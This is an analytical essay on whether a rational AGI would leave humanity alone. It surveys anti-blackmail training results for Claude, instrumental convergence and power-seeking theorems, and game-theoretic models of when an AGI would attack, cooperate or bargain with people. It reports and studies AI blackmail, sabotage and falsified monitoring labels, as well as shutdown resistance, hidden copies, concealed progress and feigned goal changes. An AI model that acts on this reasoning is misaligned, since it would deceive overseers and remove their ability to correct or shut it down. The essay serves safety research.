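*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about this constitution and on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and they found that improvements of this kind survived later reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to encourage beneficial traits directly, and also reports that the improvement spread to other tasks and settings.

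Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in Anthropic's test, according to *Teaching Claude why*. That is a large improvement, but a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Later models may also have read about the blackmail scenario, which Anthropic published in 2025. Other misbehaviour has continued. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers.

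### Where the good behaviour comes from

The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 come close to separating the effect of rationality from that of training. The researchers trained the same starting model on different sets of examples, and its rate of misaligned behaviour ranged from 22% to about 1%. The model didn't need to become much better at reasoning or learn that blackmail is wrong for the rate to fall. Greater ability didn't reliably lower the rate, since Claude Opus 4, the more powerful model of the same generation, was more prone to this behaviour than Sonnet 4.

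Someone who agrees with Kant could answer that explanations worked better than examples because the model grasped the reasons and acted on them. This answer has some merit, since a model that learned nothing general from advice about, say, a copyright dispute would have no basis for behaving better when it controlled a company's email. Understanding probably helps this training carry over to new situations, and a more capable model might learn more from it.

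But Anthropic chose which reasons the model learned. Training on stories in which AIs put their mission above human life might generalise just as well, and the experiments give no reason to expect a model to reject such stories because it reasons well. The "reasoning" in the training data was also just the AI's explanation to the user, since the researchers had switched off its longer private reasoning. The results show that training on such explanations changes behaviour, but they don't establish whether the model then acts for those reasons in the way a person might.

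The original claim holds only if an AGI's rationality would make it spare people. These studies support a different claim, that developers can train a system that understands human values to act on them more often. That might protect humanity just as well, but it would depend on people choosing the right values, noticing gaps in the training and testing the result properly. Even the developers of Claude 4, who were experts in AI safety, had done most of its training for good behavior in conversations where it could only talk.

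## What a rational agent does when its goals differ from ours

If neither training nor reason gives an AGI good values, Premise 3 might still hold, because a machine that cares only about chess or mathematics has no hostility toward people and might leave them alone. Instrumental convergence is the main reason to doubt this, because even such a machine needs to stay switched on and gather resources, and people may get in its way.

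### The chess-playing robot

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined a robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot maximises expected utility by comparing the futures its actions could lead to. If a roboticist unplugs it, it will win no more games, so preventing this becomes an instrumental goal. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and its utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

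Money would help the robot too, because it could buy chess books and hire tutors. More computing power would let it search further ahead. It therefore has a reason to rob banks and break into computers, and also to improve its search methods, since it has to make each improvement only once and benefits for the rest of its existence. Copies of itself in several places would protect it against accidents. It would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

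Omohundro thought a system would act on these tendencies, which he called "drives", unless something explicitly contradicted them. A robot that also counted a large enough penalty for each person harmed would leave the roboticist alone. He therefore recommended giving such systems cooperative goals, and creating laws for them and ways to enforce those laws.

How far a goal extends matters as much as what it is, because goals that cover more of the world or more of the future lead to larger instrumental goals. Russell explains why an agent would try to survive by noting that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. But as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, a coffee-fetching robot needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. Similarly, a robot that wants to win one game this afternoon has little use for a bank's money, while one that wants to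 win as many games as possible, without end, could always use more.

### Five goals that many agents share

Bostrom generalised the argument to a wide range of final goals and situations, and discussed five instrumental goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue.

The first is survival. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own existence. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any one copy, as long as something with the same goal survives.

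The second is keeping its final goals, which Bostrom considers even more fundamental than survival for such software. He allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify the change, so that they trust it in a deal. People who decide to have a child may also expect to start valuing something they don't value yet.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this second goal. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't being instrumentally irrational, because it no longer has the goal it would be failing to serve. This works if instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has at that moment. But an agent that maximises expected utility also looks ahead. Before the roboticist changes its program, the chess robot can predict that the change will lead to fewer wins, and it can judge that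 result by the goal it still has.

Better reasoning is a third instrumental goal, because it improves most kinds of decisions. But it has drawbacks, and an agent with a good adviser may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He expects an agent to want more intelligence most strongly when its goals are almost unlimited and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

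The fourth goal is better technology, which turns the same materials and energy into more of what the agent wants. But a technology that is better for one agent can be worse for another. For example, the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have been right that the looms would harm their interests.

The fifth instrumental goal is acquiring resources. With advanced technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, and even a modest goal may not limit how much of them an agent wants. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences and more computers. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it has made 32.

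Suppose that the agent's first count leaves a 1% chance of a mistake, and that each further count divides that chance by 100. The second count raises the probability of success by 0.0099 and the third by only 0.000099. The gain never reaches zero, so an agent that loses nothing by counting will never stop. If the agent values success at 1 and loses 0.001 with each count, it will make the second count but not the third. Even a small loss can therefore end the search for resources, but it must be a loss by the agent's own standards.

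Bostrom adds that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise these instrumental reasons. This undermines the hope that greater rationality would make an AGI safer. A simple chess robot may let someone unplug it because it doesn't foresee the consequences for its chess. A more rational robot with the same goal would foresee them and be better at preventing them. It would also recognise the drawbacks and risks of resisting, so it wouldn't necessarily resist more often, but if its goals are misaligned, it will hold back only when doing so serves those goals.

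### Whether the argument assumes a drive to dominate

Some researchers think these fears project human ambition onto machines. In a 2019 article, *Don't fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence itself, so an intelligent machine need not have it.

They are probably right that a machine need not have such an urge. Bostrom also warns against expecting human passions in machines, and notes that people accumulate a great deal of wealth to gain status, friends and mates. An AGI without these desires would lack some of the usual human motives for seeking power.

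But the argument for instrumental convergence doesn't require any such motive. Bostrom compares instrumental goals to filling out a tax return. Nobody has a natural drive to do it, but most people do because they would otherwise get into trouble that interfered with the things they care about. The chess robot has the same kind of reason to avoid being unplugged, and it could stop the roboticist without feeling ambition, fear or hatred.

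The objection is stronger if it means that intelligent machines need not have far-reaching goals. Most technology works without wanting anything, and the philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic in the same way. He sets the question aside to examine the rest of the argument. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that intelligence may not require goals, but expects people to build increasingly goal-directed systems anyway, because a system that can carry out complex plans on its own can replace human labour. If so, the lack of a natural drive to dominate gives us limited protection, since people will give the machines goals.

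### A theorem about keeping options open

The chess robot is only one example, and its designer may have chosen an unusually dangerous goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tested the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by asking what would be best for most goals an agent might have.

In this model, an environment is a finite set of states, such as positions in a game. In each state, the agent chooses an action that moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

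Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)],

where the average is taken over the reward functions that the agent might have. V\*(s) is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent could collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward of s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't change it. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

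In a small example, an agent has two choices. One leads to shutdown, a single state it can never leave. The other leads to a room with three exits, each ending in a state where the agent can stay forever.

| First choice | End states available |
|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 |
| Enter the room | 3 |

A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it compares the four possible end states, one of which is shutdown. If their rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is best with probability 3/4. With 999 other end states instead of three, that probability rises to 99.9%. The calculation doesn't assume that the agent has a desire to survive, since shutdown is usually not the best end state simply because it is one of several.

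The agent's preference for avoiding shutdown depends on how much it values future rewards. At γ = 0, it considers only the next state, so the room and shutdown are equally likely to offer the higher reward, and the preference disappears.

If the rewards are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has power 1/2, the average of a single random reward, and the room has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three. The room's power matches the 3/4 probability only because the rewards are spread evenly. Under another continuous distribution, the probability would still be 3/4, but the power could differ.

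Turner and colleagues proved a more general result that doesn't require independent rewards. They take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states. If the four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to arrange them. Shutdown has the reward of 4 in six arrangements, and in the other 18 the agent does better by entering the room.

The condition is that one option's possible futures must include a copy of the other's. This means that swapping the labels of some states would turn every future available under the smaller option into one available under the larger. The agent must also be unable to reach the states involved except by taking one of the two options. The larger option is then better in at least as many shuffles as the smaller one is. For a very patient agent, comparing the states or cycles of states where it could end up is enough.

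*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens this result. In a simple environment from the earlier paper, avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the shuffles, whereas the original proof guaranteed only half. In Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other end states, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

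Having more power isn't always better, however. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route keeps three end states available, while another leads more directly to two of them. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first route has power 3/4 and the second 2/3. Yet the first is the best choice only a third of the time, because the best end state is usually one of the two that the second route reaches sooner.

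They also stress that the theorem applies to optimal policies in finite environments, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and often see only part of their surroundings. They conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so an AGI's goals wouldn't be chosen at random.

### From useful to catastrophic

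Thorstad argues that writers on instrumental convergence often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- **Useful:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
- **Pursued:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Pursued to catastrophe:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

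Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He does pursue money in ordinary ways, and hopes to receive his salary every month, but that is very far from seeking control over everyone.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning depends on what it takes to promote a goal. If any increase in the probability of success is enough, then something that raises it from 50% to 50.01% counts as useful, even though few agents would give up much for so small an increase.

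Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. If an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing new technology or hoarding resources first would make the person wait longer.

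A common reply is that a superintelligence could acquire power much more easily. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. That is true of downsides such as guilt or the loss of a quiet life. But delay and the risk of failure are downsides for agents with most far-reaching goals. Greater ability reduces both, so his billionaire example would be less reassuring if the person in it could make a billion dollars in an afternoon.

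Gallow also examined what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found only three biases. The agent would favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires and choices that give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, though in particular situations these can also give the agent more choices later.

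Suppose, to illustrate the bias against chance, that an agent has three plans. Two have certain outcomes, and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. The agent's utilities for all four outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The coin toss's expected utility is the average of two draws, so it is less often extreme and less often the highest of the three. The coin toss is the best plan about 30% of the time, compared with about 35% for each certain plan, which is a real bias but not enough to predict a catastrophe.

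Gallow's results weaken the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but they don't show that an AGI would be safe. An agent with random desires, given a simple choice between taking power and leaving it alone, might still have even odds of taking it. Tarsney observes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is "more than enough to worry about".

Thorstad's main objections to the theorem concern how it counts possible goals. In an example he calls Dreamland, the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. An agent can move freely within the network but can never leave, and each state might involve only counting sheep. Suppose the network has nine states and the room in the earlier example still leads to only three. If the rewards are random and independent, the best of the 12 states is in Dreamland with probability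 9/12, or 3/4. The reasoning that favored avoiding shutdown now favors entering Dreamland.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If agents would treat all the sheep-counting states as one because they are so similar, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the fact that shutdown is only a single state is also little evidence that they will avoid it.

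This is a good objection to predicting an AGI's behaviour by counting states. It doesn't affect the chess robot, which would refuse to enter Dreamland because there are no games to win against good players there. Omohundro starts from a particular goal and asks what would help to achieve it. Developers want AGIs to run businesses, discover medicines and do other work, most of which requires a system to keep running and to have resources. The goals developers choose may therefore favour survival more reliably than random goals do, but they may also include many reasons not to hurt anyone.

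Thorstad also argues that we can't predict an agent's behaviour by counting the ways its values could be shuffled. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two outcomes would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes would create many more shuffles that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. He argues that an AGI with reasonably good training and some capacity for moral learning would likewise not owe its good behaviour to luck.

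That may be right, but it makes safety depend on the training. The theorem is least informative about systems whose developers know what goals they have produced. Where developers are uncertain, many goals remain possible, and it matters again what most of them would lead an agent to do. Thorstad also takes his own moral upbringing for granted when he compares an AGI with himself, and an AGI's developers would have to reproduce that upbringing.

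He adds that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown, which isn't the same as seeking control over humanity. An agent could keep a secret backup to make itself harder to switch off, and never seek anything more. Power in the theorem's sense doesn't have to be sinister either, since an agent that wanted to save whales would also benefit from being better placed to achieve its goals. Resistance to shutdown would still remove one of the simplest ways for people to correct a mistake. Experiments have tested whether current models resist shutdown.

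### The attraction of near-absolute power

Tarsney examines what is true in instrumental convergence without relying on rewards collected step by step. He starts with the probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent can produce. In his simplest sense, an agent gains power if it can still produce every distribution it could before, plus some new ones.

An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that gives it more power in this sense, because the new possibilities may help and it can ignore them if they don't. If an option would expand an agent's abilities in every direction, as gaining money, energy or computing power might, every agent that maximises expected utility would prefer that option and accept at least a small risk to get it, unless it doesn't care which outcome occurs.

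Tarsney treats survival as roughly a case of this kind. A surviving agent can usually do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened without it, but it also has other options. This is a reason to expect many agents to favour survival, provided they give up nothing to survive. The milk example shows how having to give something up can change their preference.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of power can predict the choices of every kind of random agent. His proof uses two options. With four possible outcomes, for example, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table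 gives the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad result, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good result. They want different kinds of power, so we can't tell which option they will choose just from knowing that they seek power.

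The difficulty disappears with absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes the benefits of both options in the table, so no rational agent that maximises expected utility would prefer less power if it could gain absolute power without sacrificing anything. Complete certainty is unrealistic, but being nearly certain of getting nearly anything is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, except those that already expect a very good outcome or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek power.

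The prediction is much weaker in a world where many agents remain powerful. Trying to gain control would be risky and might mean giving up other things the agent values. Whether an attack would be worthwhile depends on its chances of success and on what the agent could gain by cooperating instead. An agent can also gain power without taking it away from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, any one of whom could have chosen the toppings because the others would have gone along. But when agents want incompatible things and won't give way, one agent's power to get what it wants limits what the others can do.

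This matters especially for the proposal to let an AGI make decisions for humanity. Goertzel's AI Nanny would start with near-absolute power and would only have to keep it. If its goals differed even somewhat from the intended ones, it could have a strong instrumental reason not to hand over control when it was supposed to. An adviser with no direct control would find it harder to gain that much power, though it might still seek influence through the people it advised.

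### Why people rarely seek total control

People have the same instrumental reasons as the chess robot. They can't achieve most of their goals if they are dead, and money and influence help with nearly everything. Yet very few try to rule the world, which would be surprising if instrumental reasons were as powerful as the argument implies.

One explanation is that people care about more than one thing. Thorstad notes that most people would find world domination unappealing even if they thought they could achieve it. Heylighen argues that warnings about instrumental convergence are based on an agent with a single overriding goal, whereas an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world needs many values to stay flexible and balanced. In his view, a superintelligence wouldn't see having several values as a flaw to remove.

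An AGI with several values could still seek more resources, because resources are useful for many goals. If it valued chess, mathematics and architecture, it could want more computers for all three. Having several values makes obsession less likely, since a person who wants friends, music and a quiet life has reasons not to spend decades conquering the world. But an AGI's variety of values would protect people only if human welfare were one of them, or if conflict with people threatened the others.

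Many human restraints come from circumstances rather than character. One person can't overpower everyone else, and a would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey. Bostrom observes that agents may gain little from acquiring more resources if they lack the technology to do so easily, or if they compete with others of similar power. That people rarely attempt total control is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if it were easy.

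Laws also restrain people whose consciences don't stop them from doing harm. Omohundro compared his chess robot to a human sociopath. He cited estimates that sociopaths make up 4% of the population, 20% of prisoners and more than half of those convicted of serious crimes, and noted that laws and their enforcement usually keep sociopaths from causing harm. Even if only one person in a million would take total control when given the chance, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion. Something other than conscience must explain why none of them has ever ruled the world.

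An AGI would share some of these restraints, but several would weaken as it became more capable.

| Restraint on people | Would an AGI share it? |
|---|---|
| They would probably fail | Yes, while people or other systems could stop it |
| They need other people's help | At first, but less if it could copy itself and run the machines it depended on |
| They fear punishment | Perhaps, if people could shut it down or take away something it valued, and it had no copies elsewhere |
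| They are content with a limited amount | Only if its goals could be satisfied and it counted the cost of going further |
| They care about others | Only if its developers succeeded in giving it such values |

A human ruler needs the help of followers, who have goals of their own and can desert, leak plans or change sides. Copies of an AGI might all have the same final goal, so an order that would horrify an army might cause no disagreement among them. But an early AGI would still depend on people for electricity, repairs and new computer chips, which would give it a reason to keep them alive for as long as it needed them. Bostrom warned that if a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

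Unlike the other restraints, conscience doesn't depend on the agent being weak. A person who cares about others has a reason not to enslave them even when nobody could prevent it. An AGI that cared about people in the same way could become more capable without becoming more dangerous to them, and its skill at planning would help it avoid harming them by accident. But it would have to care about their freedom as well as their comfort, or it might still disempower them.

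## Whether a rational agent would cooperate with humans

An AGI that cares nothing about people might still leave them alone, because it could lose more than it gained by fighting them. This is the last way to defend premise 3, and it assumes nothing good about the AGI's values. It does require that cooperation remain the AGI's best choice even after the AGI becomes much more powerful, and that the terms leave people in control of their own future. People often test the argument by showing that the AGI would lose a lot in a conflict, but they also need to show that it wouldn't expect to gain more.

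### Ethics as a strategy

The AI researcher Mark Waser argued in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014), as he first had in 2008, that most goals are easier to achieve with help from others, and that an agent with enough foresight would realise this. He was answering Omohundro's comparison of AIs to human sociopaths. Ignoring everyone else's interests works only briefly, he wrote, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". On this view, ethics is the best strategy for any agent with goals.

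Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways that greater intelligence might make an agent kinder. The agent might benefit from being kind, develop a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each insufficient, or unlikely unless designers deliberately arranged it. They replied to Waser that an AI might be too powerful for humans to threaten.

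Lincoln Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) describes a talk in which Fox explained that being kind for one's own advantage depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward. Fox's example was how people treat horses. Owners fed and stabled working horses because they needed them, but people kept far fewer once they had engines.

Cannon objected that the animal rights movement is growing even though animals can't reward or punish anyone. That is true, but its supporters care about animals, so its growth is evidence for the value of good goals and doesn't show that self-interest protects the weak. He also asked whether a machine could succeed at chess if it destroyed the setting that makes chess possible. A chess robot would have a reason to keep some good players alive, or to build artificial ones, but not to keep the other eight billion people alive.

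Waser replied that a diverse group of agents performs better than a single enormous one, so sociability will eventually prevail even if nobody can threaten the AI. But an AGI could get this benefit without humans by creating a variety of other AIs. Waser also conceded that a poorly designed AI could be "sociopathic for long enough to be a problem".

Waser concluded that people's moral sense, rather than their rationality, restrains them, and he proposed giving machines moral emotions that they couldn't alter. As a warning, he described Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own rules. One rule earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the discoverers of every valuable idea. The programmer eventually had to prevent Eurisko from changing a small part of its code. Waser's remedy may be good, but it relies on designers, and in proposing it he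 gives up the claim that rationality alone would make an AGI safe.

### When an attack pays

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asked when an AI indifferent to humans would start a conflict with them. He argued that an AI with only a moderate chance of winning is less dangerous than one sure to win, because its attack would be less likely to succeed and because the option of cooperating would give it less motive to attack.

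His reasoning leads to a simple rule. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, and let V, F and C be the values of victory, failure and cooperation, all judged by the AI's own goals. An attack pays when

pV + (1 − p)F > C,

which is the same as

p > (C − F)/(V − F),

provided that victory is better than failure. Suppose victory is worth 100, failure 0 and cooperation 40. An attack then pays if its chance of success is above 40%. If cooperation is worth 90, the chance has to be above 90%. The other rows in this table change the value of failure or victory.

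| | Victory | Failure | Cooperation | An attack pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| People offer better terms | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| People can punish a failed attack | 100 | −50 | 40 | 60% |
| Hidden copies would survive a failed attack | 100 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| The AGI could do more with what it won | 400 | 0 | 40 | 10% |

Greater capability makes an attack more attractive by raising the chance of success, and it can also make failure less harmful to the AGI and victory more valuable. It could raise or lower the value of cooperation, because a more capable AGI can gain more by working for people but needs less from them. If its chance of success reaches 99% in the starting case, even cooperation worth 98 is less attractive than an attack.

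People can lower the chance that an AGI's takeover attempt would succeed by securing their computers, limiting what the AGI controls and making sure other systems can stop it. They can make failure worse for the AGI by finding its hidden copies and threatening to take away things it values. They can also offer it more for cooperating. Shulman suggested that if people can't build reliably safe AIs, they might build ones whose demands are easy to satisfy, and credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what those AIs would get by cooperating and what they would get by taking over.

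An AGI whose utility is proportional to its share of the world's resources would need 90% of them to get 90% of its maximum utility from cooperating. Another AGI might get 90% of its maximum utility from a thousandth of the world's resources, which people could easily spare. However, a modest goal can still produce an unlimited demand for resources. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants only 32 paperclips could keep using resources to become more certain that it has made them. Developers would also need enough control over an AGI's goals to ensure that few resources would satisfy them. This may be easier than making the goals good, but it still depends on training.

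Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, finds that an acquisitive superintelligence would refrain from taking everything under "surprisingly weak conditions". One idea he uses is that a ruler with a stake in everything its subjects produce has a reason to let them prosper. For example, a ruler might be able to seize everything now and get 100, or collect 30 in taxes every year. If it values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, the taxes are worth 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300, so it does better by taxing its subjects than by ruining them.

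This calculation leaves out the option of replacing the subjects with machines. If machines could use the same land and energy to produce 50 a year for the ruler, they would be worth 500. The online essay *Instrumental Convergence* takes this gloomier view. It predicts that a superintelligence would have many strange preferences, none of them best served by keeping people happy, alive and free, and that it would prefer to share the future with as few other superintelligences as possible. Even if Thompson is right, an AGI that stops short of taking everything could still disempower people by permanently ruling and taxing them.

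### Why rational parties still fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree to a settlement that reflects its likely result without fighting.

Suppose an AGI and humanity both want resources worth 100. The AGI would have a 60% chance of winning a war for all of them, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AGI therefore expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and humanity expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any agreement that gives the AGI between 50 and 70 leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting would.

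An agreement that both sides prefer to war may still be terrible for people. Suppose an AGI and humanity are dividing 100 units of resources. If the AGI has a 99% chance of winning a war for all of them and would lose only 1 unit's worth by fighting, it will accept no less than 98 units, which leaves humanity with at most 2. Two percent of a galaxy might be plenty, but if they are dividing the Earth, or control over its governments, the agreement could be an existential catastrophe.

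Fearon identified three reasons why rational parties might fail to agree: they have private information and gain by misrepresenting it, they can't make binding promises, or the thing they want can't be divided.

Private information would be a serious problem because people might not know how powerful the AGI was. Suppose war costs each side 10, as before, and people think the AGI is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of winning. A weak AGI would accept 10, and a strong one would demand 70. If people offer 70, they are certain to avoid war and keep 30. If they offer 10, a weak AGI accepts and they keep 90, but a strong one attacks and they expect only 20 − 10 = 10. The low offer is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50 on average, so people who cared only about resources would choose it and accept a 50% chance of war, even though neither side had reasoned badly.

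People who considered extinction far worse than losing the resources would make the higher offer, but then a weak AGI could profit by pretending to be strong. A strong AGI can't prove its strength just by announcing it, because a weak one could make the same announcement. It could prove its strength by demonstrating a flaw in people's defences, but they would then repair the flaw. An AGI that planned a surprise attack would instead try to look weak. However, developers can inspect an AI's program and run copies of it in simulated situations, an advantage that governments lack when they face a rival.

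Binding promises are harder to make when one side is growing stronger. Suppose people and an AGI are dividing resources worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but each side loses 10 from the fighting. The AGI has a 30% chance of winning this year and will have a 90% chance next year. If people try to shut it down now, they expect 70 − 10 = 60. If they wait, the AGI will be able to demand at least 80, and they will keep no more than 20. The AGI could promise to take only 30 forever. Both sides would prefer this to fighting now, since people would keep 70 and the AGI expects only 20 from a fight this year. But the AGI would gain by breaking the promise next year, so people have no reason to believe it and may decide to fight while they are still more likely to win.

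The AGI can predict this too, which gives it a reason to hide its progress or attack first. States also face this problem, but their power usually shifts over years or decades, while an AI system could become much more capable within months. Human promises are also hard to trust, because a government that promised never to shut an AGI down could change its mind or be replaced by one that broke the promise. A court can enforce a contract between two people who distrust each other, but no court could enforce one on an AGI more powerful than the court's own government.

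Fearon found indivisible stakes less convincing as a cause of war, because the parties can usually share what they're fighting over across time or compensate whoever gives it up. Computers and energy are easy to divide. Control over an AGI's off switch looks harder to divide, but people and the AGI might agree that nobody could use the switch without an independent body's consent. However, people can't accept compensation for their own extinction. If the AGI needed every atom on Earth to fully achieve its goal, and expected to win a conflict, no bargain would satisfy both sides.

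### Goals that change to make a deal

An AGI might be able to make promises that no human government could, because it might be able to rewrite its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explores this possibility with a story about an AGI that cares only about making paperclips. When it reaches roughly human-level intelligence, its programmers become frightened and ask how it could reassure them.

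The AGI considers promising to look after the programmers. But it realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and that they probably know this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It later adds what the rest of humanity wants, since people it doesn't care about would also have reason to switch it off. It also makes its code easier to read, so that people can check its goals. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

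This would solve the broken-promise problem, because the AGI would stay restrained after the shift in power. It is also a more general version of Häggström's exception for bargains and threats. Miller and colleagues identify three conditions for such a change in goals. The AGI must expect that adopting new goals would better serve its old ones, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly.

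The argument for cooperation is weak because it requires others to be able to observe the AGI's goals. Suppose people will switch off an AGI they don't trust, so that it makes no paperclips. If it really changes its goals, they will let it continue and it will make 50. If it only pretends to change, it will make 100 if it succeeds and none if it is caught. With a 60% chance of getting caught, pretending yields 40 paperclips on average, so an honest change is better. With a 20% chance, pretending yields 80 and is the better choice. The AGI in the story makes an honest change because it expects to fail at deception, but a more capable one might expect to succeed. It might also plant a hidden mechanism to restore its old goals later. The changed AGI in the story worries that its past self may have done this, so it searches its own code.

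Miller and colleagues also considered how the result depends on an AGI's rivals. An AGI far more powerful than anyone else has no reason to change its goals to please others. One with a few strong rivals would probably make some changes. Among many equally matched AGIs struggling to survive, each might give up nearly all its original goals for ones that help it survive and influence the others. In their story, these AGIs end up giving human welfare a small weight, mainly because one of them had adopted it earlier. They concluded that none of this weakens the arguments about the risks of AGI.

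An agent that changes its own goals can also become harder to control. Omohundro pointed out that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge so that others would believe its threats. The AGI in the story also gives itself an extreme aversion to yielding to blackmail. People might regard "behave or we'll switch you off" as a reasonable warning, but an AGI could treat it as blackmail and make itself unwilling to yield. The threat of punishment for a failed attack would then no longer deter it, even though the punishment would still hurt it.

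### Legal rights and a social contract

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed making cooperation more attractive by giving AIs legal rights. They argued that a misaligned AGI and humanity would start in a prisoner's dilemma like the arms race, except that each side would be tempted to disempower or destroy the other. Laws against needless cruelty to AIs would hardly change this. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommended giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. People and AIs could then make many small trades, and each side would lose future trades if it attacked.

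The payoffs from the arms-race example show how this could work when the two sides meet repeatedly. An AGI that cooperates gets 3 in every round. One that cheats gets 4 once, then 1 in every later round because people no longer trust it. If δ is the chance of another round after each one, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Even a moderate chance of future business is enough. But this assumes that people can still retaliate. If a single attack disempowers them permanently and gives the AGI 4 in every round afterwards, attacking is better for any value of δ.

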